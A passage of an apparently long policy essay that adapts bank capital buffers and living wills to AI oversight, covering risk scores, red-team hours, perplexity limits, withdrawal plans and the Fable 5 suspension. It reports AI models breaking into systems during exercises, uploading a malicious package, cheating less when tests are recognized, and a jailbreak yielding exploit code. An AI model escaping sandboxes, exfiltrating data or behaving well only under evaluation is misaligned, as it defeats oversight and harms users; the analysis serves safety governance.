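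ECAR suits general-purpose agents better than a reserve based on revenue, because it depends on what an agent is allowed to do as well as on the underlying model. Mehta would start with systems that developers use internally, but the formula would also work for a bank. Suppose the bank's anti-money-laundering agent runs on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the agent can only read payment records, it might score 0.2 for autonomy and 0.05 for reach, which gives an ECAR of 3 × 10^24. With email, code and a company card, it might score 0.7 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, and its ECAR would be about ten times higher.

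Autonomy and reach each have a range of uncertainty, and the coordinator uses the top of each range. A developer that discloses less gets a wider range and a higher score. The rule penalizes developers for withholding information, but it cannot make them disclose what they do not know about their own models.

### Scoring a research agent

Mehta applies the measures to an imaginary Model X, a research agent used by about 400 people at a developer. It took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It has many tools and can work on long tasks, but it cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70, with a range of 0.55 to 0.85. Only staff use it, but it can write to the system that automatically tests and assembles the company's code, which finished products depend on. Its reach is therefore 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25.

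The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. The top of each range gives 6.4 × 10^25. This puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. Mehta attributes this placement to the developer's partial disclosure of the agent's tools. But disclosing the rest would not be enough to move Model X out of that tier, because a reach of 0.25 would give 5.25 × 10^25 even if autonomy were exactly 0.70. The developer would also have to resolve the uncertainty about reach.

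The next measure is Cumulative Red-Team Hours, the time experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Mehta multiplies the hours from each group of testers by one weight for the group's independence and another for its access to the model. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can see all the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who use the customer interface with raised limits, and 0.2 for those with ordinary black-box access.

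| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X is 412 weighted hours short. The developer's own team would need about 1,370 more hours to close the gap. The institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, but only 412 if it could see the model's internals. The weights therefore give developers a reason to open their models to outsiders. This incentive may be the most useful part of the design, since outsiders often get worse access than staff.

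The last measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1. Testers run the model on a standing set of hostile prompts and long tasks, and measure how consistently it refuses harmful requests, follows policy and restrains its use of tools. Model X scores 0.62, below the required 0.75, because its refusals become less reliable on long tasks in unfamiliar conditions.

Given these results, the coordinator would stop the agent from sending data to destinations outside an approved list and suspend its access to the code system until an independent audit. The developer could not give the agent more users or tools. Independent evaluators would have to test it before anyone reconsidered its tier. Weak testing and a low robustness score each raise the buffer, so the developer gains nothing by skipping tests.

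But these restrictions could lead to their own removal. Cutting the agent off from the code system reduces its reach, and Mehta wants the coordinator to recalculate ECAR whenever reach changes. With a reach of 0.05, the cautious estimate would fall to about 1.3 × 10^25, well below the strictest tier, and the developer could ask for the access back. The required evaluation would only delay this. To prevent it, the coordinator would have to score the agent on the reach it would have without the restrictions. Bank regulators don't have this problem because a bank's loans are just as risky after it raises more capital.

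### Why a sandboxed model scores near zero

Because ECAR multiplies its factors together, a factor close to zero brings the whole score close to zero. If the developer sealed Model X in a sandbox and its reach fell to 0.001, the cautious estimate would be about 2.6 × 10^23, roughly 200 times below the strictest tier.

That score would be fair if sandboxes always contained the models. In the exercises that led to Anthropic's break-ins, a coordinator would have given reach a score near zero, because nobody intended the models to have internet access.

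Mehta's correction is to set a small minimum value of reach for every model above some level of capability, but he does not give a figure. A minimum of 0.05 would bring the sandboxed Model X up to about a quarter of the strictest tier's threshold. Putting it in that tier would require a minimum of about 0.2, which is higher than Mehta's central estimate of reach for the same agent with 400 users and a route into the company's products. A small minimum would stop a developer from treating a sandboxed model as harmless, but it would not bring in the strictest controls, and someone would still have to test the sandbox.

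### Buffers that tighten in a boom

Banks look safest during a lending boom, because few borrowers default while credit is easy. Regulators can therefore require extra capital, called a counter-cyclical buffer, while lending grows quickly. They lift this requirement when losses arrive, so that banks do not all have to cut lending at the worst moment.

The usual guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between household and company debt, as a share of the country's annual output, and its long-run trend. Under the Basel Committee's formula, the suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 percentage points and rises steadily to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. If debt is 160% of output and the trend is 154%, the gap is 6 points and the suggested buffer is 1.25%. The bank with $80 of risk-weighted assets would need another $1 of capital. Authorities can depart from the formula,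 and banks normally have up to a year to raise the money.

Mehta's equivalent tightens when AI capabilities surge and relaxes when progress slows. His Capability Surge Index tracks how fast the combined ECAR of the leading developers' most advanced models has been rising. It also includes progress on standard tests of agents and any dangerous ability that crosses a preset threshold. Crossing a threshold can tighten controls immediately, before the trend reflects it.

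The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could decide what to do. Some judgment is unavoidable because officials cannot distinguish a useful advance from a reckless race by the index alone, just as they cannot distinguish healthy financial growth from reckless lending by the credit gap alone. A government could abuse that discretion to punish a developer or spy on its work. Mehta treats this as a serious limitation of his scheme, and wants the law to limit how officials use the reports and require the legislature to renew the scheme periodically.

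The index measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders, which Mehta counts as an advantage but is a technical flaw. The most agentic system always scores 1 for autonomy. If every developer's agents became much more autonomous at the same pace, no autonomy score would rise, and only the index's other inputs could reflect the change. An older, unchanged agent would score lower when its rivals improved, though it would be no safer. A fixed scale would avoid both problems.

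Relaxing the requirements is also harder to justify than in banking. A bank builds its buffer to use in bad times, but nobody would want less testing after a serious AI incident. Mehta favors relaxing the requirements partly because rules that visibly ease in quiet periods are more likely to survive a change of government. But a pause in progress does not make existing models safer, and developers may use the pause to give those models more tools and customers.

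One surge in pretraining progress began in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make in predicting text, measured before the later stages of training, had been falling by about 0.022 a year since 2022, then began to fall by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster.

An index of raw computing might have missed a surge like this. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. With 10^26 FLOP and the same autonomy and reach, Model X would have an ECAR of at most 2.1 × 10^25 and fall below the strictest tier. The result therefore depends heavily on how the coordinator converts better training methods into "effective"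 computing. One way is to compare how well models predict text, which several people proposed in late 2026 as a separate yardstick.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, and one that always gives it 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

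*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures on November 22 and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If he is using natural logarithms, as is common, that is a perplexity of about 2.

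In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such a limit is cruder than Mehta's buffers, which are meant to rise gradually.

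Perplexity suits general-purpose models in that nobody has to list a model's tasks to calculate it. However, it does not show which abilities a model has. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointing out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but set out three drawbacks. The most basic is that perplexity doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports the Anthropic figures in Kaplan's reply. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5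 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

Mowshowitz finds a longer gap in OpenAI's chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress made in those years.

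Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade a limit by changing training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. Capital rules without risk weights have a similar side effect, because they encourage banks to hold riskier assets.

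These objections are strong against using perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that, and he had himself named advances outside pretraining as a problem. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers some measures that a developer can already report, including the share of AI research done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, thinks automated research and monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. The figures would come from a developer's internal records, so an examiner would need to check them.

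Even an imperfect limit could be worth having. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and hope that developers would amend the standard as problems appeared. But they suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become a superhuman AI researcher with further training. They also warn that developers would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. A thief could take these methods, or a company that broke the limit could catch up very quickly.

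### Delay without a score

The simplest restriction is a delay, which doesn't require measuring risk. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It was also postponing the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

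A fixed waiting period resembles a capital rule without risk weights, since a mildly dangerous model waits as long as a very dangerous one. How much the wait helps depends on what people do during it. Six full-time testers from a national institute could complete the 412 weighted hours of testing that Model X still lacks in two working weeks if they could see its internals. With the institute's present access, they would need 13 working weeks. The wait helps much less if nobody outside the company may test the model.

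### How developers could game the scores

Mehta thinks gaming is the most important way his scheme could fail, because developers would have the same incentive as the banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk of default. He also takes his remedies from banking. Evaluators would score autonomy and reach using standard tables, which would work like the output floor on banks' models. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one, and outside auditors could penalize misreporting.

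A developer could still lower its scores by splitting one agent into several. If it replaced an agent that has a reach of 0.25 with five connected agents that have a reach of 0.05 each, and Model X's other figures stayed the same, each of the five would have an ECAR of about 1.3 × 10^25. None would enter the strictest tier, although together they could do as much as the original agent. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to score connected agents as one system.

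A developer could easily add testing hours by paying contractors to repeat routine attacks, so Mehta would discount time spent on weaknesses that others had already explored. Hours are also a poor measure of automated testing, because software can try thousands of attacks in the time a person tries a few.

Evaluation awareness can inflate the robustness score even if the developer is honest. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when the prompt described the task as a benchmark. A model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test would earn a high score for consistency. Reusing the same tests makes this worse, because developers can train on them and models may learn to recognize them.

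Under a limit on perplexity, developers would want their models to look worse, the reverse of their usual incentive. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

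Some distortions are unintentional. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each has a total loss of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss is 0.70 per token. If the other splits it into 140, its loss is 0.50 per token, and it looks much closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set.

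### Where the comparison with banks breaks

A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so a false figure in one place leaves a mismatch somewhere else. Borrowers and other banks also have their own records of the same transactions. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no such equation to audit. If a developer scores an agent's autonomy at 0.5 instead of 0.7, no other figure has to change. Records of chips and electricity can help check training compute, but not autonomy or robustness.

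Bank supervisors also learn from markets, because lenders charge a bank more when they think it has become riskier. No market continuously prices the danger that a developer's models pose to outsiders. The proposed catastrophe bonds would create such a price if investors could work out what it should be. Not having one may matter less than it seems, because market warnings can come very late. The run on Silicon Valley Bank began only the day before regulators closed it.

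Speed is a more serious difference. Credit cycles last for years, while Mehta expects AI cycles to last weeks to quarters and would shorten the period over which the index measures change to match. But OpenAI's acceleration began in February and the company published the data in late November, so a coordinator relying on public figures would have been nine months late. Frequent confidential reports would fix the delay, but there would still be too few models to measure short trends reliably. Cotra and colleagues had only 13 models from more than three years. A trend measured over a few weeks might depend on one or two models, and the coordinator could easily mistake an unusual result for a surge.

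AI also has no lender of last resort. When depositors demand cash faster than a sound bank can sell its assets, the central bank can lend it the money, and can keep lending because it creates money. This can stop a panic from destroying sound banks, although it does not repair bad loans. Regulators can therefore set capital requirements knowing that banks have another defense if their buffers run out.

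If a misaligned AI system spreads across many networks, no institution can supply what is needed to stop it. Switching to another supplier may restore a bank's service, but it does not recall a leaked file or shut down a copy running on someone else's computers. Mehta concludes that measures taken beforehand matter more for AI than for banks, and a buffer no stronger than a bank's would probably be too weak.

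### The charge of false assurance

Mehta anticipates the objection that his scheme would look rigorous but lack the conditions that make bank supervision work. Its scores are estimates based on other estimates, its cycles may be too fast for careful judgment, and the American agency he has in mind is not inclined to enforce safety rules. A minister told that a model scored 0.81 for robustness might believe that someone had shown it to be safe.

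He answers that he is borrowing what Basel's tools do, not their exact form. He says a pilot would calibrate the scores and might prove them wrong. That is a fair defense of a pilot, but the exercises he plans would not test the scores very well. They would simulate events such as an insider stealing a model or several developers making sudden advances, then measure how quickly the coordinator sorted the reports and how long an intruder went unnoticed. The results would show how well people respond to an emergency, but not whether a model that scores 0.62 is more dangerous than one that scores 0.81.

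A better test would score models before release and compare the scores with what the models later did. Anthropic's break-ins would be a good first case, because its pre-release audits had not suggested misbehavior that severe. If those results would have given Mythos 5 a robustness score above 0.75, the threshold would not have protected against that danger.

Until someone has done this for many models, the coordinator could avoid much of the false assurance by using bad scores to tighten controls but never using good scores to loosen them. The buffers would then only get stricter, though, and Mehta doubts that such rules would last.

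## Living wills and plans for withdrawing an agent

Buffers make a bank less likely to fail, and a living will is a plan for what to do if it fails anyway. This kind of plan also suits the bankruptcy of a developer whose customers depend on its agents, but it is poorly suited to withdrawing an agent that works but has become dangerous.

### What a living will contains

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large US banks to write living wills that show how they could go through bankruptcy quickly and in an orderly way.

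To write a living will, a bank first lists its critical operations, the services whose sudden end would hurt the wider economy, such as processing payments for other banks. It then maps its legal structure. A large banking group can contain hundreds of companies, and the one that processes payments may rent its computers from a sister company. If the sister company closed, payments would stop even though the payments company was healthy, so the bank has to show how the rental contract would survive.

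The bank also estimates how much capital and cash its important subsidiaries would need if the bank failed. Most of the largest American banks plan to put only the parent company into bankruptcy. The parent's shareholders and bondholders would take the losses, while the subsidiaries would stay open using money set aside in advance.

When the Federal Reserve (2025) released parts of 64 living wills, it explained that each has a public section and a confidential one. The public section summarizes the bank's strategy. Most of the detail an official would need if the bank failed is confidential.

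The Fed and the FDIC review the plans together. If both find that a plan is not credible, they declare a deficiency and the bank has to submit a better one. A bank that fails to do so may face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth, and may eventually have to sell parts of its business. A less serious weakness is a "shortcoming", which the bank normally has to fix in its next plan.

In 2024 the regulators found a weakness in the plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase for winding down their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices such as interest rates (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review*, 2024). Banking Dive reports that Citigroup improved the systems it uses to forecast the capital and cash a wind-down would require. In May 2026, almost two years after the finding, the regulators declared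 the problem fixed at all four banks (Federal Reserve, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters*, 2026). An AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years.

The latest review, published on September 29, 2026, covered 15 other large banks. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the regulators doubted whether American Express's plan was feasible but found no formal deficiency in any of the 15 plans. The American Express plan was the company's first since it moved into a stricter regulatory category in August 2024 (American Express, *2025 Resolution Plan*, 2025).

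Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC and sits on the FDIC's board, voted against sending American Express the feedback letter on its resolution plan. In *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026), he objects that the regulators told the bank to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it did not. He also thinks regulators have pushed banks too far towards structuring themselves around possible failure instead of serving their customers. His first complaint is stronger, because a company can't fix its plan if regulators don't tell it what is wrong.

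### What the failures of 2023 showed

Silicon Valley Bank filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC in December 2022. Regulators closed the bank three months later, on a Friday, with no buyer ready. By Sunday the government had used an emergency exception to protect every depositor, including those with balances above the insurance limit. The FDIC then ran the business through a temporary bridge bank until First Citizens agreed to buy most of it, more than two weeks after the closure.

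When Credit Suisse failed in March 2023, it had a resolution plan that Swiss authorities had worked on for years, but the government instead arranged a weekend takeover by UBS with public guarantees. In a crisis, officials may abandon a plan that looks slow or risky, however carefully the bank wrote it.

The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, wants to replace the long narratives in banks' resolution plans with rapid access to critical operational data during a failure (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform*). Later in June 2026, the FDIC proposed reducing the planning requirements for big banks (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that some people welcomed the cuts while others had lingering concerns. Gould goes further than Hill, saying he is "skeptical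 that there is much incremental value in this exercise" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback*).

Hill's emphasis on data seems right for AI too. If a developer failed, 500 pages on strategy might be less useful than an up-to-date list of the hospitals and banks that use its agents, with a telephone number for each.

### When the developer goes bankrupt

Suppose the company that developed the bank's anti-money-laundering agent runs out of money. It owes billions to cloud companies and bondholders, but its agents still work as well as before.

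The model's weights are computer files. The developer has copies, and the cloud companies that host the model for their own customers may have them too. The files are useless to the bank unless someone pays for the chips and staff that run them. If nobody does, the service stops, and so does every product built on the model, including the one that FIS sells.

American bankruptcy law gives the developer some time. A filing freezes most existing debts, and the managers can usually keep the business open under a court's supervision. They still have to pay for new computing. If running the models costs $10 billion a year, they need about $27 million a day, or $2.5 billion for 90 days. Customers' continuing payments would cover some of that, and a developer that stopped training new models might make a profit on running the old ones. The living will could require the developer to keep enough cash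 to cover any shortfall, much as a bank keeps cash for its subsidiaries.

The bank has no urgent reason to revoke the agent's credentials or interrupt its tasks, because the agent is not the problem. If a new company takes over the service, the bank issues new credentials, lets current cases finish under the old ones, and checks that the new company runs the same version of the model.

The bank's best option is to keep using the same agent under a new owner. A bridge company could run the service for a few months while it looked for a buyer, as the FDIC's bridge bank did. If no buyer appeared, the bank could switch to another developer's model, which it would have to validate, or return the work to its staff.

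A bankruptcy judge would have to approve any sale, and the process is designed mainly to get a good price for the creditors. Nobody would be responsible for checking whether the highest bidder could protect the weights from theft or would keep the safety staff. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but a careless American buyer would be harder to stop. A law could fix this by giving an AI supervisor a veto over the sale and the power to appoint a temporary operator.

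An AI living will would also need to include safeguards among the critical operations. The classifiers that block hacking requests and the monitors that read agents' records earn no revenue of their own, so a manager short of cash might turn them off first, and customers would not notice until something went wrong.

The bank might prefer to hold a copy of the model. American bankruptcy law lets a company that uses software under license keep using it even if the bankrupt owner cancels the license. But a bank that sends requests to the developer's computers has no copy. The developer could leave a copy with a trusted third party, who would release it to the bank if the service stopped, as some software suppliers do with their code. That copy would be another target for thieves, and the bank would still need somewhere to run it.

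### When an agent has to be withdrawn

Suppose the developer is financially sound, but the bank discovers that its agent has been copying customer files to an outside server. The bank needs to stop the agent's work, and the order in which the bank acts matters.

1. It revokes the agent's credentials for payment records, email and the company card, and blocks its outside connections. If the bank stopped the model first, a program that the agent had written could go on running with the same credentials.
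2. It stops the tasks in progress and everything they started, including scheduled programs and requests to other agents. Staff then look for work left half done, such as a frozen account whose owner has received no explanation.
3. It preserves the records and notes the exact version of the model, so that investigators can replay what happened.
4. It warns FIS and the developer, which have to work out whether other customers face the same fault.
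5. It gives the work to people, or to a different system that it has already validated.

If the fault lies in the model, the developer has to block access for every customer, including those who reach the model through a cloud company, and limit its own staff's use of the model. It should keep at least one secure copy of the weights, because researchers can't study a deleted model. An older version may be a poor replacement, since it could have the same fault.

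The bank can stop its own agents, FIS can withdraw its product, and the developer can withdraw the model from everyone. The developer may see a pattern across hundreds of customers where the bank sees only one strange case, but it may lose revenue by acting on it. A government could overrule all three if it had the legal power. A withdrawal plan should name who decides at each level and who takes over if that person is unavailable, because an agent can do a lot of damage while executives try to reach each other.

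### Copies and effects that survive a shutdown

Bank resolution works partly because a bank's debts are legal claims, so a court can order creditors to wait and most of them have to obey. A copy of an AI model runs on any suitable computer, whatever a court has ordered. Turning off the developer's service therefore stops only the copies that the developer or its partners control, and a stolen copy would keep working.

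A developer that has openly released a model's weights cannot recall them. It can ask websites to remove the files, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, so the last realistic time to withdraw an open model is before its release.

In early 2026, many companies and local governments in China adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A national cybersecurity center warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The regulators could tell organizations under state control to stop using OpenClaw, but the restriction did not affect copies elsewhere.

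As a second safeguard, Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies cut off the hardware a runaway model needs to spread. This could work fairly well for the largest models, which need expensive chips that relatively few companies rent out, but it would work less well for a smaller model that can run on a private machine.

An agent's effects can also outlast it. After Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package during a test, stopping the model would not have removed the package from the fifteen systems that installed it. Shutting down an agent also doesn't return a payment or make a leaked file private again. Someone has to find each effect and repair it if possible, which is why the agent's records matter. In bank resolution, by contrast, officials can usually find the losses in the bank's own accounts.

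### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The best evidence on sudden withdrawal comes from June 2026, when an American government order led Anthropic to turn off its two newest models.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| June 12 | The government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone |
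| June 26 | The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government lifted the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own products, with the cloud companies to follow |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the company announced the suspension the same day. A developer can therefore turn off a frontier model for all its customers within hours, though restoring access took 19 days in this case.

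Although the government had not asked for a complete shutdown, Anthropic suspended the models for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, tells developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this. More generally, a developer can limit a withdrawal to dangerous users or uses only if it already knows who its users are and what they do.

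The order also covered Anthropic's own employees who were foreign nationals. In a real emergency, such an order could take a faulty model away from some of the people best able to find the fault.

It is doubtful whether the danger justified the disruption. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the company first had to work out what it was supposed to fix. Gould made much the same complaint about the American Express letter.

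Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". No published standard specified what Anthropic had to do to restore access to the models. A living will for AI should include such a standard, because without one customers cannot tell whether to wait or to replace the agent.

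Vercel, a company that gives programmers access to many AI models through one service, told its users that it did not know if or when Fable 5 would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order*.

A sudden withdrawal would usually cause more disruption than Fable 5's did. The model had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. The episode also did not test the harder parts of withdrawing an agent. Officials feared that people would misuse the model, and nobody had to find programs it had left running or copies outside Anthropic's control.

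Smaller withdrawals have also taken far longer to reverse than to carry out. Google paused its Gemini model's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, after users complained about historically inaccurate pictures, and began restoring it about six months later. No developer appears to have published results from a drill in which it withdrew a widely used model without warning. A useful drill would measure how long it took for the last credential to stop working, how many tasks stopped halfway, and how many customers could carry on by other means.

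### Promises to pause

The closest AI companies had come to a living will was a pledge made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and committed in it to pausing development if its safety measures were inadequate. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, citing the difficulty of acting alone. A developer that stops while others continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Mehta notes that the new version of the policy replaced the pause commitment with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. A policy director at METR feared a "frog-boiling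 effect", in which risk rises gradually with no clear threshold to trigger a decision.

Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody. But a risk report can describe a danger without committing anyone to act on it. Bank supervision doesn't rely on such promises, because regulators can penalize a bank whose living will is not credible, and its competitors face the same rules. A legal duty to pause would address much of Anthropic's concern about acting alone, at least among developers in the same country.

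Mehta thinks the change increases the need for a formal equivalent of the living will. He proposes "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans" for safely interrupting or retiring dangerous models. Their main benefit would be to reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. For example, a developer writing one might discover that the model it would have to shut down also powers the monitor for its newest model.

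### Emergency plans and kill-switch bills

Emergency planning may be a better guide than bank resolution for withdrawing a dangerous agent. Chinese law divides disaster response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery, and guidelines from September 2025 apply these four phases to generative AI. For the rescue phase, Zhang and colleagues recommend suspending or restricting both public and internal access to a critically dangerous model. If only public access were restricted, a developer could close the public service while its own agents continued to work on the company's code.

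They also recommend regular exercises that simulate past accidents and near misses. Such plans depend on someone noticing the emergency, and some of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months. California requires a developer to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. These deadlines, though short for a company, give an agent a long time to act.

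Two bills in Congress would require a way to turn models off. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

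Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would fine a company up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns about $137 million a day, so even the larger fine would take only about 15% of its revenue. If it thought a shutdown order was mistaken, it could afford to disobey for weeks, although it would probably face a court order too.

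The option to throttle a model is the bill's best feature, because it spares officials the OCC's old problem of having a single, drastic penalty. An official who can slow a model down, or remove its access to code, is more likely to act early and does less harm if the alarm is false. The bill leaves another federal agency to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers, so its scope depends on rules that nobody has written. Controls at the developer also do not affect copies of the model held elsewhere.

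Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a similar measure, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent in September. This procedure skips the usual debate and fails if a single senator objects (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, agrees with Paul, who wanted Congress to understand AI regulation better before acting. We can infer little from the defeat about how many senators would vote for the bill, but members of both parties had already expected AI legislation to stall. In Stanciuc's *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (2026), the Democratic senator Mark Warner says that Congress never acts until something shocks it.

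In June, the government stopped Fable 5 without a kill-switch law by using export controls, which had nearly the same effect. But export controls depend on who uses a model, not on how dangerous it is, so they would be an awkward way to stop a faulty agent whose users were all American.

### Supplier exit plans and the cost to users

Banks already have to plan for losing an important supplier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to have and test exit plans for technology services that support critical or important work. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects banks to prepare both for an exit they choose and manage over time and for a "stressed" exit after the supplier fails.

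These rules transfer to AI agents almost unchanged, and they apply to the bank, which already has a supervisor. An exit plan for the anti-money-laundering agent would name a backup system or a team of investigators, keep the case records in a form others can read, and list every credential to revoke. It would have to cover the failure of Anthropic and of FIS, since either failure would stop the agent.

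European rules expect contracts for critical services to include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to a replacement. A bankrupt developer might be able to do that if it had the cash, but a developer that has withdrawn a dangerous model cannot.

Suppose the bank handles 2,000 alerts a day and suddenly loses the agent. With the agent's help, an investigator needs ten minutes for each alert, so 42 people can do the work. Without it, each alert takes an hour, and the same people can handle only 336 a day. An interruption as long as Fable 5's, about 12 working days, would leave a backlog of roughly 20,000 alerts. If the staff then worked enough overtime to clear an extra 200 a day, they would need 100 working days to catch up, and some launderers would have moved their money by then.

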